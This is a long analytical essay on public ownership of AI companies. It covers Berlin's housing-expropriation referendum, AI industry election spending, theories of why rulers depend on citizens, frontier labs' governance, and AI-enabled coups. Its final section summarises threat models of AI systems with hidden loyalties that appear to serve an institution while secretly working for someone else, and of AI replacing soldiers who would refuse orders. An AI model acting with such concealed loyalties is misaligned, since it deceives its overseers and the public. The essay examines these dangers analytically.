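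In September 2021, Berliners voted on a proposal for public ownership, rather than just answering a poll about one. A campaign called Deutsche Wohnen & Co Enteignen ("expropriate Deutsche Wohnen and co.", after one of the city's largest landlords) proposed taking over the Berlin housing of private companies that owned more than 3,000 flats there, and compensating the companies. A public body would run the flats, and tenants, staff and other residents would have most of the say.

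About a million people, or 57.6% of voters, voted yes. As of late November 2026, the city had not taken over any flats under the plan.

*Ein Durchbruch, aber kein Selbstläufer* (Hoffrogge 2026), an article sympathetic to the campaign, explains that the organisers had put a resolution to the voters instead of a law, which left the Berlin parliament free not to write one. The governing Social Democrats, Greens and Left Party appointed an expert commission, which reported in June 2023 that the constitution allowed the takeover. By then a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats was in office, and it did not act either.

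Voters were partly responsible for this delay. In February 2023 Berlin repeated its 2021 election because of organisational failures, and the Christian Democrats, who opposed the takeover, came first. People who wanted the flats to be publicly owned may have cared more about other issues, or the party's supporters may largely have been people who had voted against the takeover.

The campaign began work on a second referendum, this time on a binding law. Drafting it took three years, because Germany had never used Article 15 of its constitution, which allows the state to take land, natural resources and means of production into common ownership. On 20 September 2026, the Left Party won the Berlin election with 25.7% of the vote after campaigning mainly on rents and promising to carry out the 2021 decision.

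On 17 October the Left, the Greens and the Social Democrats agreed on an outline for a coalition. In Linke, Grüne und SPD Berlin's *Mehr gemeinsam, mehr Berlin* (2026), the parties put housing first and described it as the city's central challenge. The Social Democrats' leader, Steffen Krach, had clearly opposed expropriation during the campaign, according to Berliner Morgenpost's *So will Rot-Grün-Rot die Vergesellschaftung umsetzen*. He now accepted a takeover as the price of a compromise, but a smaller one than the voters had approved:

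| | Referendum of 2021 | Outline of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | More than 3,000 flats in Berlin | At least 10,000 flats in Berlin |
| Flats each company keeps | None of its Berlin stock | 10,000, plus any built since the start of 2021 |
| Flats taken over | About 220,000 to 240,000 | About 160,000 |
| Compensation | Left to a later law | At most €16 billion |

The cap works out at €100,000 per flat, which Gross points out in *Vergesellschaftungspläne* is well below market value. The city would borrow the money and repay it from rents. Gross cites a calculation that basic rents might have to rise by 30% to cover the repayments, but the Left disputes this. Vonovia, which owns about 130,000 of the city's flats, says the plan would not survive in court. It had already stopped all its plans to build in Berlin, citing the takeover debate.

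The national government is another obstacle. In July 2026, before the Berlin election, its coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats resolved to stop German states from taking over private housing companies, taz's *Koalition zum Wohnen* reports. According to interior ministry details in Deutschlandfunk's *Investitionsschutzgesetz* (2026), a state would have to prove a "compelling necessity" by showing that building and subsidies had failed, and it would have to pay full market value in cash. Either condition could block Berlin's plan. But the national government may lack the power to pass a simple ban. Several lawyers cited in wallstreet-online's *Vergesellschaftung verbieten?* think such a law would need a positive aim, such as creating more housing.

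At the end of November the three Berlin parties were still negotiating. They hoped to finish early in 2027 and planned to hold a vote of their members in January, according to Berliner Abendblatt's *Heiße Phase der Berliner Koalitionsverhandlungen startet*. Under the October outline, the new government would settle the financing in 2027 and present a bill in mid-2028, almost seven years after the referendum.

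Berlin's politicians ignored a clear vote for five years, which they were free to do because it was not binding. But a party that campaigned on the issue then won an election, and its prospective partners gave way on part of it. Tenants pay rent every month and know who their landlord is, so the issue still mattered to them after five years. Supporters of public AI ownership may not have that advantage. A flat also loses little of its value during such a delay, unlike an AI model.

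### AI money and the American elections of November 2026

The United States has no national referendums, so Americans could not hold a Berlin-style vote on AI companies. They could only choose candidates, and on 3 November 2026 they elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate.

The AI industry had prepared for these elections for more than a year. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in promised funding. It aimed to elect candidates who favoured light national rules for AI and to oppose those who wanted stricter state rules. Meta formed its own committees for state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. The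 companies were fighting mainly over regulation. None of these groups was founded to promote public ownership, so supporters of the Sanders bill had no comparable source of money.

The cryptocurrency industry had shown in 2024 how such spending can work. Its main committee, Fairshake, which also drew much of its money from Andreessen Horowitz, spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a prominent critic of the industry. Most of its advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Brown lost, though Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, so nobody can be sure the money decided the race. But other politicians could see that opposing the industry might put their seats at risk. In June 2025, 18 Democratic senators joined most Republicans in passing a bill on digital currencies that the industry wanted.

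For the same reason, the share of an AI committee's candidates who win is a poor measure of its power. Committees tend to back people who are likely to win anyway. They may have more influence over politicians who drop a popular proposal so that committees won't spend money against them.

Voters can counter this only if they care enough about an issue to change their vote. Most Americans say it is important to keep AI under human control, but people can call many things important when a pollster asks about each separately. In an election they choose between two candidates who differ on prices, immigration, health care and many other issues. Sweden's Social Democrats won in 1982 despite their unpopular wage-earner funds because voters cared more about other issues. Likewise, public ownership of AI will not win many elections if voters support it but rank it low.

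Data centres are more likely to affect how people vote because people can see them and may blame them for their electricity bills. In November 2025, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices, each with about 60% of the vote. The campaign was largely about rising bills, and the growth of data centres was part of the argument. Earlier that year, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents protested. In Gilens's data, too, middle-income Americans won mostly by blocking changes. A council can block a building in a single vote, whereas public ownership of AI companies needs a new national law.

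### From a majority opinion to a law

An American bill must pass the House and the Senate and then go to the president. In the Senate, opponents can keep a debate going indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. A bill with 59 supporters can therefore fail, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. The digital currency bill got the 60 votes it needed because the industry had won support in both parties.

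Congress can override a presidential veto only with the votes of two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. President Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, and his term runs until January 2029. He has spoken warmly about a public partnership in AI companies, so he might sign a bill for modest stakes, but he has never endorsed a compulsory transfer of half their shares. A party that controlled only the House could do little more than pass such a bill and campaign on it.

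Congress can avoid the 60-vote rule through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority. A tax that companies pay in shares might qualify. The rest of the Sanders bill looks vulnerable, because senators can object to any provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its main purpose. That probably includes the rules on electing directors, choosing commissioners and separating AI companies from their parents. Reconciliation would therefore favour giving the public a stake in AI companies without control over them, and the president could still veto the bill. A Senate majority could also abolish the 60-vote rule, but many senators value the protection it gives them when they are in the minority.

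Each of these steps gives organised opponents another chance to stop the transfer. The AI companies need to succeed only once, by persuading 41 senators or the president, or by convincing a court that the transfer takes property without compensation. Even if the transfer survives every step, a later Congress could sell the shares, as later governments did with British steel and Sweden's funds.

Berlin's example suggests how a majority can overcome such obstacles. A campaign there kept pressing one demand between elections, and a party tied its own success to that demand. No similar campaign or party commitment on the ownership of AI has yet emerged in the United States. If half of the Americans who told Verasight they "somewhat" supported the transfer lost interest, 45% would still back it, but few politicians would fear losing their seats over it. A wave of layoffs caused by AI could change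 that quickly, because people who have lost a job tend to vote on it.

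## Why do rulers need the population, and what would AI change?

Layoffs caused by AI might win votes for public ownership, but they would also leave those voters with less power. A government that loses an election usually leaves office, partly because it could not govern for long if workers, taxpayers and soldiers refused to cooperate. Researchers have explained this dependence in three main ways, each emphasising a different group, so they differ on what AI would have to replace before rulers could ignore the public.

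### Revolt and the right to vote

In the nineteenth century, the elites who ran Britain and other Western countries gave the vote to poorer people, who then used it to tax those elites. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites were trying to prevent revolution. They could have handed out money instead, but the poor would have known that the payments might stop once the danger passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it let the poor set taxes in later years too.

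In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can overthrow the elite and share out the economy, though the revolution destroys part of it. They prefer revolution if

μH / λ > h

Here H is the average income, h is a poor person's income, λ is the share of people who are poor, and μ is the share of the economy that would survive a revolution. The poor revolt if their share of what survives would be more than they have now. In some years μ is high enough to make revolution tempting, and in quiet years it is zero.

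Suppose 80% of people are poor and earn 1 each, while the rich earn 16 each, so the average is 4. If half of the economy survives a revolution, each poor person gets 2.5. With the vote, the poor could tax everyone at 60%, the highest workable rate in this example, and share the proceeds equally. Each would then have 2.8 every year, which is better than revolution. The rich could instead keep power and offer the same 2.8 only in years when the poor could revolt. If the poor value next year's income at 95% of this year's, that offer satisfies them only if each future year has at least an 82% chance of being such a year. Otherwise the rich must give them the vote.

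A population that constantly threatens its rulers may, surprisingly, get money instead of votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, responded with a welfare state.

The history fits the theory fairly well. Britain gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. After revolutions broke out in France and parts of Germany in 1848, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out.

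However, elites may have extended the vote for other reasons. Their values may have changed, rival factions may have wanted new supporters, or the middle class may have forced them to do it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three played a part, especially in votes for women, but think that fear of revolution mattered most in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. The more these other causes mattered, the less reason there is to expect democracy to weaken when revolution becomes impossible.

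AI could affect both sides of the inequality. Automated police and soldiers would lower μ by making a revolt likely to fail. In the example, the poor would no longer consider revolting once less than 20% of the economy would survive for them to share. But AI could also lower h by taking people's jobs. If the poor earned 0.5 instead of 1 and the average stayed the same, they would still consider revolting as long as more than 10% survived. Rulers would be safe only if AI lowered μ faster than it lowered h.

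The model also assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back. So it explains how people gained the vote better than it explains whether they would keep it once the threat that won it was gone.

### The supporters a leader cannot lose

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow ask how many supporters a leader needs to stay in office. They call these supporters the winning coalition, and the larger group they are drawn from the selectorate. In a democracy, the selectorate is all the voters and the winning coalition is roughly half of them. In a dictatorship, the winning coalition may be a few thousand officers, officials and businessmen.

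A leader with $1 billion to spend on 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million. If the leader needs 5 million supporters, the same money comes to $200 each, and roads or schools that everyone can use would probably please them more. On this theory, democratic leaders provide more for the public because they need too many supporters to bribe them all.

Supporters also have to consider what would happen if they backed a rival. The rival might pay them well at first and later replace them. In a simplified version of the theory, a supporter stays loyal if

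z + F ≥ b + (W/S)F

where z is what the leader pays now, b is the rival's immediate offer, and F is the value of the later payments that only insiders receive. The fraction W/S is the chance of remaining an insider under the rival. Suppose that the rival offers 8 and the later payments are worth 10. If W is half of S, the leader must pay at least 3. If W is one-thousandth of S, the supporter would stay loyal for nothing, because a defector would almost certainly lose the later payments.

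*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, but they might not need one if obedient AI systems could perform the state's key functions. W might then shrink from thousands of officers and officials to the few people who control those systems. In a democracy the law sets the size of W, so AI would shrink it only if someone could ignore the law, which might require a deliberate seizure of power.

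The evidence for the theory is disputed. In 2008, Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that its creators had not properly separated the effect of a large coalition from that of other features of democracy. When Clarke and Stone did so, much of the statistical support disappeared. Courts, a free press and competing parties may restrain leaders more than the size of the coalition does, and AI would not necessarily remove those restraints.

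### Taxes and soldiers

Governments also need money and people to defend them. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Charles Tilly traced how European rulers bargained with their subjects to get both for their wars. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi argued that tax systems work only if most people pay without constant coercion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on both books to argue that states invested in education and extended political rights because they depended on their citizens.

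The core of this account is that a ruler will make a concession if

C < R − r

where C is the cost of the concession, R is what the ruler can raise from a willing population, and r is what the ruler could raise by force. If willing taxpayers would provide 40 and unwilling ones 25, the ruler can profitably concede anything that costs less than 15. Now suppose that a handful of AI companies pay 38 of the 40 whatever the public thinks. Even a complete tax revolt would cost the ruler only 2. The same reasoning applies to armies, with drones in place of the companies.

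A ruler who needs healthy, educated subjects has a reason to build schools and hospitals, but not necessarily to let them choose the government. The Soviet Union taxed its people heavily and raised enormous armies without competitive elections. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a ruler's need for the population can take time to lead to democracy. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian governments and became democracies about two generations later.

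### A strike before and after automation

In a simple example, an economy produces 100 a year, and one controller keeps whatever the population does not receive. A general strike would cut output by 60. If workers demand 20, the controller can pay and keep 80, or refuse and be left with 40 after a strike. The controller is better off meeting any demand below 60 than facing a strike.

Once machines do most of the work, a strike removes only 5. The controller keeps 95 by refusing the workers' demand for 20, but only 80 by accepting it, so the controller refuses and the workers get nothing. The most they could get falls from just under 60 to just under 5, even though the law, including the right to strike, has not changed.

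Economic growth might soften this. If output rose to 1,000 and a strike removed 5% of it, workers could still get almost 50. They would live nearly as well as before, but would have little say over the other 950. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich while losing influence, and distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet their basic needs.

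The output lost to a strike can also differ greatly from the strikers' share of the work. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. They were a tiny part of the workforce, but airlines could not fly safely without someone doing their job. President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and the strike failed because supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept much of the traffic moving. In an automated economy, a few thousand people who repaired power stations might likewise have more bargaining power than millions of others, unless machines could replace them too. Whoever controlled the AI might also buy their loyalty, and the rest of the population would then gain nothing from that bargaining power.

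### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, turn this loss of bargaining power into a forecast. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Their argument has five steps:

1. Companies automate from the bottom. They stop hiring junior staff, then lay people off, and eventually replace managers. Robots later take over physical work.
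2. Money can then buy results without hiring anyone. A company can copy an AI researcher as often as it can pay for the computers, so scarce talent loses its bargaining power.
3. Companies earn their profits from AI, and governments collect most of their taxes from those companies.
4. Schools, health care and wages no longer bring in more revenue than they cost, so companies and governments cut them.
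5. People without income or useful work cannot make effective demands, so nobody has to reverse the cuts.

No one has to plan this. Drago and Laine imagine a chief executive in 2030 who can buy an AI system that does a junior employee's work better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The chief executive may like the staff and still replace them, because competitors will replace theirs. Governments face similar pressure. If one country taxes its AI companies to support its citizens, it may fall behind a country that lets its companies spend the money on better models.

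The last step is the weakest. Drago and Laine write that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organisations' hold on power, by voting or revolting. The first four steps remove only the first reason. An unemployed person has the same vote as a banker, and a majority of unemployed voters would have good reason to elect a party that promised to tax AI.

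Drago and Laine argue that political institutions eventually adapt to whatever makes states strong. In one of their examples, bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread more widely. They think liberal democracy has similarly flourished because free, educated people made countries rich and powerful, and that it will be in danger once machines can do that better. But the changes in the example took centuries, so it is weak evidence that an established democracy would collapse within a few years of losing its economic advantage.

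Drago and Laine don't think the outcome is inevitable. They point out that Norway avoided the resource curse because it was already a stable, well-run democracy when it found oil, though they doubt many countries could copy it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that even the people at the top may lose control. They observe that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, and give two reasons. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, trained and reasonably cooperative. This need is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

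AI weakens rulers' need for the population in the economy first. Firms replace workers to save money, and most households lose the wages that let them influence what gets produced by spending. Consumer spending now makes up about 70% of the American economy. But if AI companies mainly bought chips, electricity and services from one another, production could grow quickly while providing less and less of what people want.

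Culture changes as people get more of their news, entertainment and companionship from AI, which could make it harder for them to form independent opinions and organise. The state then stops needing people, because AI companies pay the taxes, machines replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order, and AI systems draft and interpret laws that few people can follow. Elections may continue throughout, but a change of government might change very little, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

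These changes overlap, and each makes the others harder to stop. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against rules that would protect them. Even a sensible remedy, such as taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, can make people depend on the state instead of on wages. The state then gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument also doesn't depend on anyone acting maliciously. Every employer, official and consumer can have good reasons to choose the AI system over a person, and those who refuse lose out to those who don't. Leaders face the same pressure: a chief executive who overrules good AI advice may lose customers, and a general who insists on approving every order may lose battles. Drago and Laine mainly fear that a few people will keep power without needing the rest, while Kulveit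 and colleagues think those few might become figureheads too. Nobody would have chosen the unresponsive rule that resulted, and removing the chief executive would not end it.

### Would people go along with it?

In both arguments the public is surprisingly passive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the danger but almost none that slows it. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of AI could cause political upheaval before AI has replaced most workers.

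Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Their direct impact was often short-lived, but he thinks today's threatened workers may do better because many are highly skilled and better placed to organise. In 2023, American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and their new contract stopped studios from requiring them to use AI. But the studios still needed them, so the result doesn't show what workers could achieve once studios had a good replacement.

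Countries may also diverge. The European Union has stronger job protection and social insurance than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can slow the introduction of AI if it fears unrest. For these reasons Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as uniform and permanent as Kulveit and colleagues expect. The criticism seems right that countries would change in different ways, but it is less conclusive about the eventual outcome, because a country that protected its workers would still have to compete with countries that did not.

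*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which rulers facing unrest choose between redistributing income, restricting automation and using repression. In the model, more automation makes repression more worthwhile, and vice versa. A plausible reason is that an employer loses little output when the police jail workers whom machines have already replaced. A government that can suppress protests also has less need to slow automation or compensate those who lose from it. Jedlička hopes, by contrast, that unrest will slow AI down. Which of them is right may depend on how democratic a country is when the layoffs begin.

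### Could the vote outlast the need for workers?

The most direct reply to both arguments is that institutions often survive the conditions that created them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because the army was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft less than two years later, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Retired people are an even better example, because their votes give them power even though most of them no longer work and none has to fight. Pensions and health care for older Americans take up about a third of federal spending, and politicians are afraid to cut either.

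However, in each of these examples people lost only one kind of leverage at a time. When the draft ended, the government still needed young people as workers and taxpayers. Retired people live alongside working relatives who expect to retire themselves, and governments still rely on people to count votes and carry out court orders. No democracy has yet had to operate with none of this support, so history offers no close parallel. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that better institutions are necessary but will not be stable on their own, so people must also stay economically useful. The main disagreement is over how long those institutions could last without the population's support.

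Another reply is that the owners of AI need the law as much as everyone else. A share in a company is worth something only if courts, banks and other owners recognise it. If one owner ignored an election, a stronger rival might then ignore that owner's property rights. Rival owners therefore have good reason to keep neutral courts and public order. But courts can protect owners without serving the majority. Britain had secure property rights long before the Reform Act of 1832, at a time when very few people could vote. The owners' need for law makes chaos less likely, but gives less assurance that they would accept a tax that most voters wanted.

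AI might also make citizens more powerful by giving everyone cheap legal advice, research and help with organising. But the same tools can also be used to shape what citizens want. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman imagines a campaign in which AI spends weeks shaping public opinion in favour of the mass deportation of undocumented migrants. It then drafts a citizens' initiative calling for the deportations and gathers the signatures in days, work that once took activists years.

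*Polarization by Design* (2025) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model in which elites still need a majority to approve their policies but can pay to change people's opinions. Elites are unsure what they will want in future, so they benefit from a divided public, where changing a few opinions can produce a majority for either side. If AI makes persuasion cheaper, they move the public towards division faster. Competition between elites can reverse this, because an elite that expects to lose power may prefer a united public whose opinions its successor will find hard to change.

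In this model, policy always has majority support, even though the population's preferences have little independent influence on it. Real people are harder to persuade than the model assumes, but it shows that those who control AI could keep holding elections without being constrained by them.

Governments could also try to replace the leverage that workers lose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) discusses an arrangement that would give people economic leverage similar to workers' power to withhold their labour. For example, if every adult controlled access to a small part of the country's computing power, a large group could refuse to lease theirs out. This would work only as long as AI companies could not run their systems without the group's share, and someone would have to enforce that condition.

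### What economic models predict about wages

Whether AI makes workers dispensable depends partly on whether it replaces them or makes them more productive. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, or how easily employers can switch between workers and AI when their relative costs change. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income only if σ is greater than 1. Below 1, workers and AI mainly complement each other, and labour's share rises.

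When σ is only moderately above 1, more AI raises wages while reducing labour's share of output. For example, if output doubles from 100 to 200 and labour's share falls from 60% to 40%, workers' total income rises from 60 to 80, while owners' income triples from 40 to 120.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share of income in twelve industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so a technology that reduced the share would raise pay in all twelve. The estimate assumes competitive markets, which is doubtful for an industry with a few leading developers. The paper also warns that democratic governments might become less stable if workers own little capital. Capital ownership is currently very uneven. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* cites research on Britain which found that the highest earners hold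 the most wealth and stand to gain most if AI raises the returns on it.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares longer-term scenarios. If AI remains a tool, inequality rises for a while, then falls back towards its earlier level. If AI can do everything that people can, wages shrink towards zero as a proportion of income from capital. The curse and gradual disempowerment both require something close to the second scenario.

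### How far away is that condition?

Labour's share of income in the United States has fallen, but it is still far from zero. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947 and down from an average of about 64% between 1947 and 2000. Most of the decline came before modern chatbots, so AI cannot have caused that part. Kulveit and colleagues cite a broader measure that has stayed near 60% for over a century, which suggests that part of the fall depends on what statisticians count.

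A drop of 10 points in 25 years is 0.4 points a year. At that rate, labour's share would take about 120 years to reach 5%. This shows only that past trends will not produce the condition soon. People who expect it within a decade or two are predicting a sharp break from the trend, because AI can improve much faster than earlier machines did.

In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. This matches the first step of the intelligence curse, in which companies stop hiring junior staff, although it could reflect other changes in those industries.

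Other research from that year found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours among those whose jobs had adopted chatbots. The Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the American job market as a whole. All of these studies cover AI models much weaker than those of late 2026, so they cannot rule out larger effects now. They do show that AI can be widely used while the economy still needs nearly all of its workers.

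Governments' other needs can be compared with the argument in the same way:

| What rulers need | Recent level in the United States | What the argument requires |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | About 160 million people on payrolls | A general strike that does little damage |
| Taxpayers | About 84% of federal revenue from personal income and payroll taxes | Revenue mainly from AI companies |
| Soldiers | About 1.3 million on active duty | Forces that can fight and police without them |
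| Consumers | About 70% of GDP | An economy that can grow without their spending |

Drago and Laine suggest watching tax revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provided about 30% of Norway's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. In the United States, corporate income tax brought in less than a tenth of federal revenue in 2025. That figure understates the government's dependence on capital, because personal income tax includes tax on investment profits, but it is still far below the level of an oil state.

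Pay would be a poor guide to whether workers were losing their leverage. In an illustrative scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while people still do the tasks that machines cannot, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers could be earning more than ever shortly before employers stopped needing them, and would have little reason to protest while they still had leverage. The damage caused by strikes would be a better guide. If a long strike barely reduced output in an industry that used AI heavily, workers there would already have lost much of their leverage, whatever their pay.

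## How could those who control AI put themselves beyond the voters' reach?

Workers would probably lose their leverage over many years, but people who already run an AI company or a government might escape the voters' control sooner. They could use AI to seize power, or stay within the law and make themselves too useful and persuasive to remove.

### Who can dismiss the chief executive?

Most frontier developers have weakened either the board's power to dismiss the chief executive or the shareholders' power to replace the board.

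SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has gone furthest. Its insiders hold Class B shares with ten votes each, and Elon Musk has about 85% of all the votes. When other insiders sell their Class B shares, the shares lose their extra votes unless Musk is the buyer. According to the company's filing, quoted in Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026), only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Musk holds that majority, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School told Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that such a clause is unusual. Founders with most of the votes normally leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the board.

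Shareholders may also find it hard to challenge Musk in court. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives Texas as its legal home, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies bar shareholders who own less than 3% from suing on the company's behalf. At the price SpaceX set for its June share sale, 3% of the company was worth about $53 billion.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, although he owns only about an eighth of the company. Wang and Binnie note that votes at Meta became more concentrated as early investors sold their shares. Meta's board could dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, have similar power at its parent company, Alphabet, because they hold just over half of the votes, although neither is chief executive.

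A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints OpenAI's directors and can replace them, and the directors can dismiss Sam Altman. But when this arrangement began in October 2025, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both boards. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation because it is a charity. Before allowing the restructuring, they negotiated conditions, including a power for the foundation's safety committee to stop a release. Voters elect both attorneys general, and OpenAI is the only one of these developers where elected officials supervise the controlling body in this way.

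Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do it, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, which would be enough. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects only three by itself, and that other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee must agree before that director can join or leave. The founders will probably control the committee, and The Standard reports that its members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. If Head Topics' account is right,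 the trust has only three certain votes and would need a fourth from someone acceptable to the founders.

Amodei is still easier to remove than Musk. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* contrasts SpaceX, where one man holds power, with Anthropic, where seven founders share it. If the founders cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg, and it disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days.

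| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Class B shareholders | Musk holds most of the Class B votes |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg can replace the board |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | The board | Page and Brin can replace the board |
| OpenAI | The board, which a charity appoints | Many of the same people sit on both boards |
| Anthropic | The board | The founders elect some directors and may have a veto over another |

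Voters have almost no part in these arrangements, which is normal. The public usually controls companies through laws and courts, and even a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss has to obey a judge. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" on safety. That may reassure people who fear a president demanding unrestricted AI, but the promise does not distinguish a president's pressure from an elected legislature's.

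### Replacing the people a coup needs

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how those who control AI might disobey the law and get away with it. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computer systems. No such AI existed when they wrote, but they noted that many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. They describe three dangers, each of which would remove a different human check on power.

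A leader could replace soldiers, officials or employees with AI systems that obey only that leader. There would then be no soldier to refuse to fire and no official to report an illegal instruction. The leader might not look like a plotter at first, because a president who commands the armed forces has an ordinary reason to want military AI that follows presidential orders. In a crisis, the military might deploy such systems before anyone had decided whether they should obey the president or the law when the two conflict.

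An AI system could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. The people who inspect, buy and command such systems would lose their veto, because they would approve a system without knowing whom it served. Forethought thinks the leaders of AI companies are most likely to be responsible, though a government official or a foreign power could be too. It considers today's deceptive AI crude and easy to detect. But inspectors might fall behind if their own AI were much weaker than the developer's, or if the developer didn't let them examine a system fully.

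If only a few people could use the best AI, rival companies, opposition parties and other parts of government could no longer discover a plot and counter it. A weapons programme would also no longer need thousands of engineers, so there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

Companies can have good reasons to limit access to advanced AI. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own, to its staff and selected organisations such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase. This gave these organisations time to fix their systems before criminals had similar tools. But it also meant that a private company decided which organisations could defend themselves first.

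Nationalisation would not remove any of these dangers, though it would change who could attempt a coup. Forethought names heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as the most likely to attempt one. In one of its scenarios, a government tries to break up a dominant AI company, and the company's chief executive uses an army of small drones to take over the capital. In another, the government has taken control of AI development, and a president uses the most powerful systems to disband a legislature that opposes him. Forethought thinks a single national project would be more dangerous than several competing ones.

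### What have coups needed so far?

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Some needed only a few battalions, because the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Plotters therefore have to make success look certain, so that nobody thinks resisting is worthwhile. An AI-enabled coup might likewise need only part of a country's forces. But past coups have also collapsed quickly once people expected them to fail.

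On 23 February 1981, about 200 armed civil guards stormed the Spanish parliament and held its members hostage overnight. Most army commanders did not join them. King Juan Carlos condemned the coup on television, and its leader in the parliament surrendered the next day.

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff obstructed the soldiers, many of whom were reluctant to use force. This gave 190 legislators time to enter the chamber and vote unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out, an order he did not carry out. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025.

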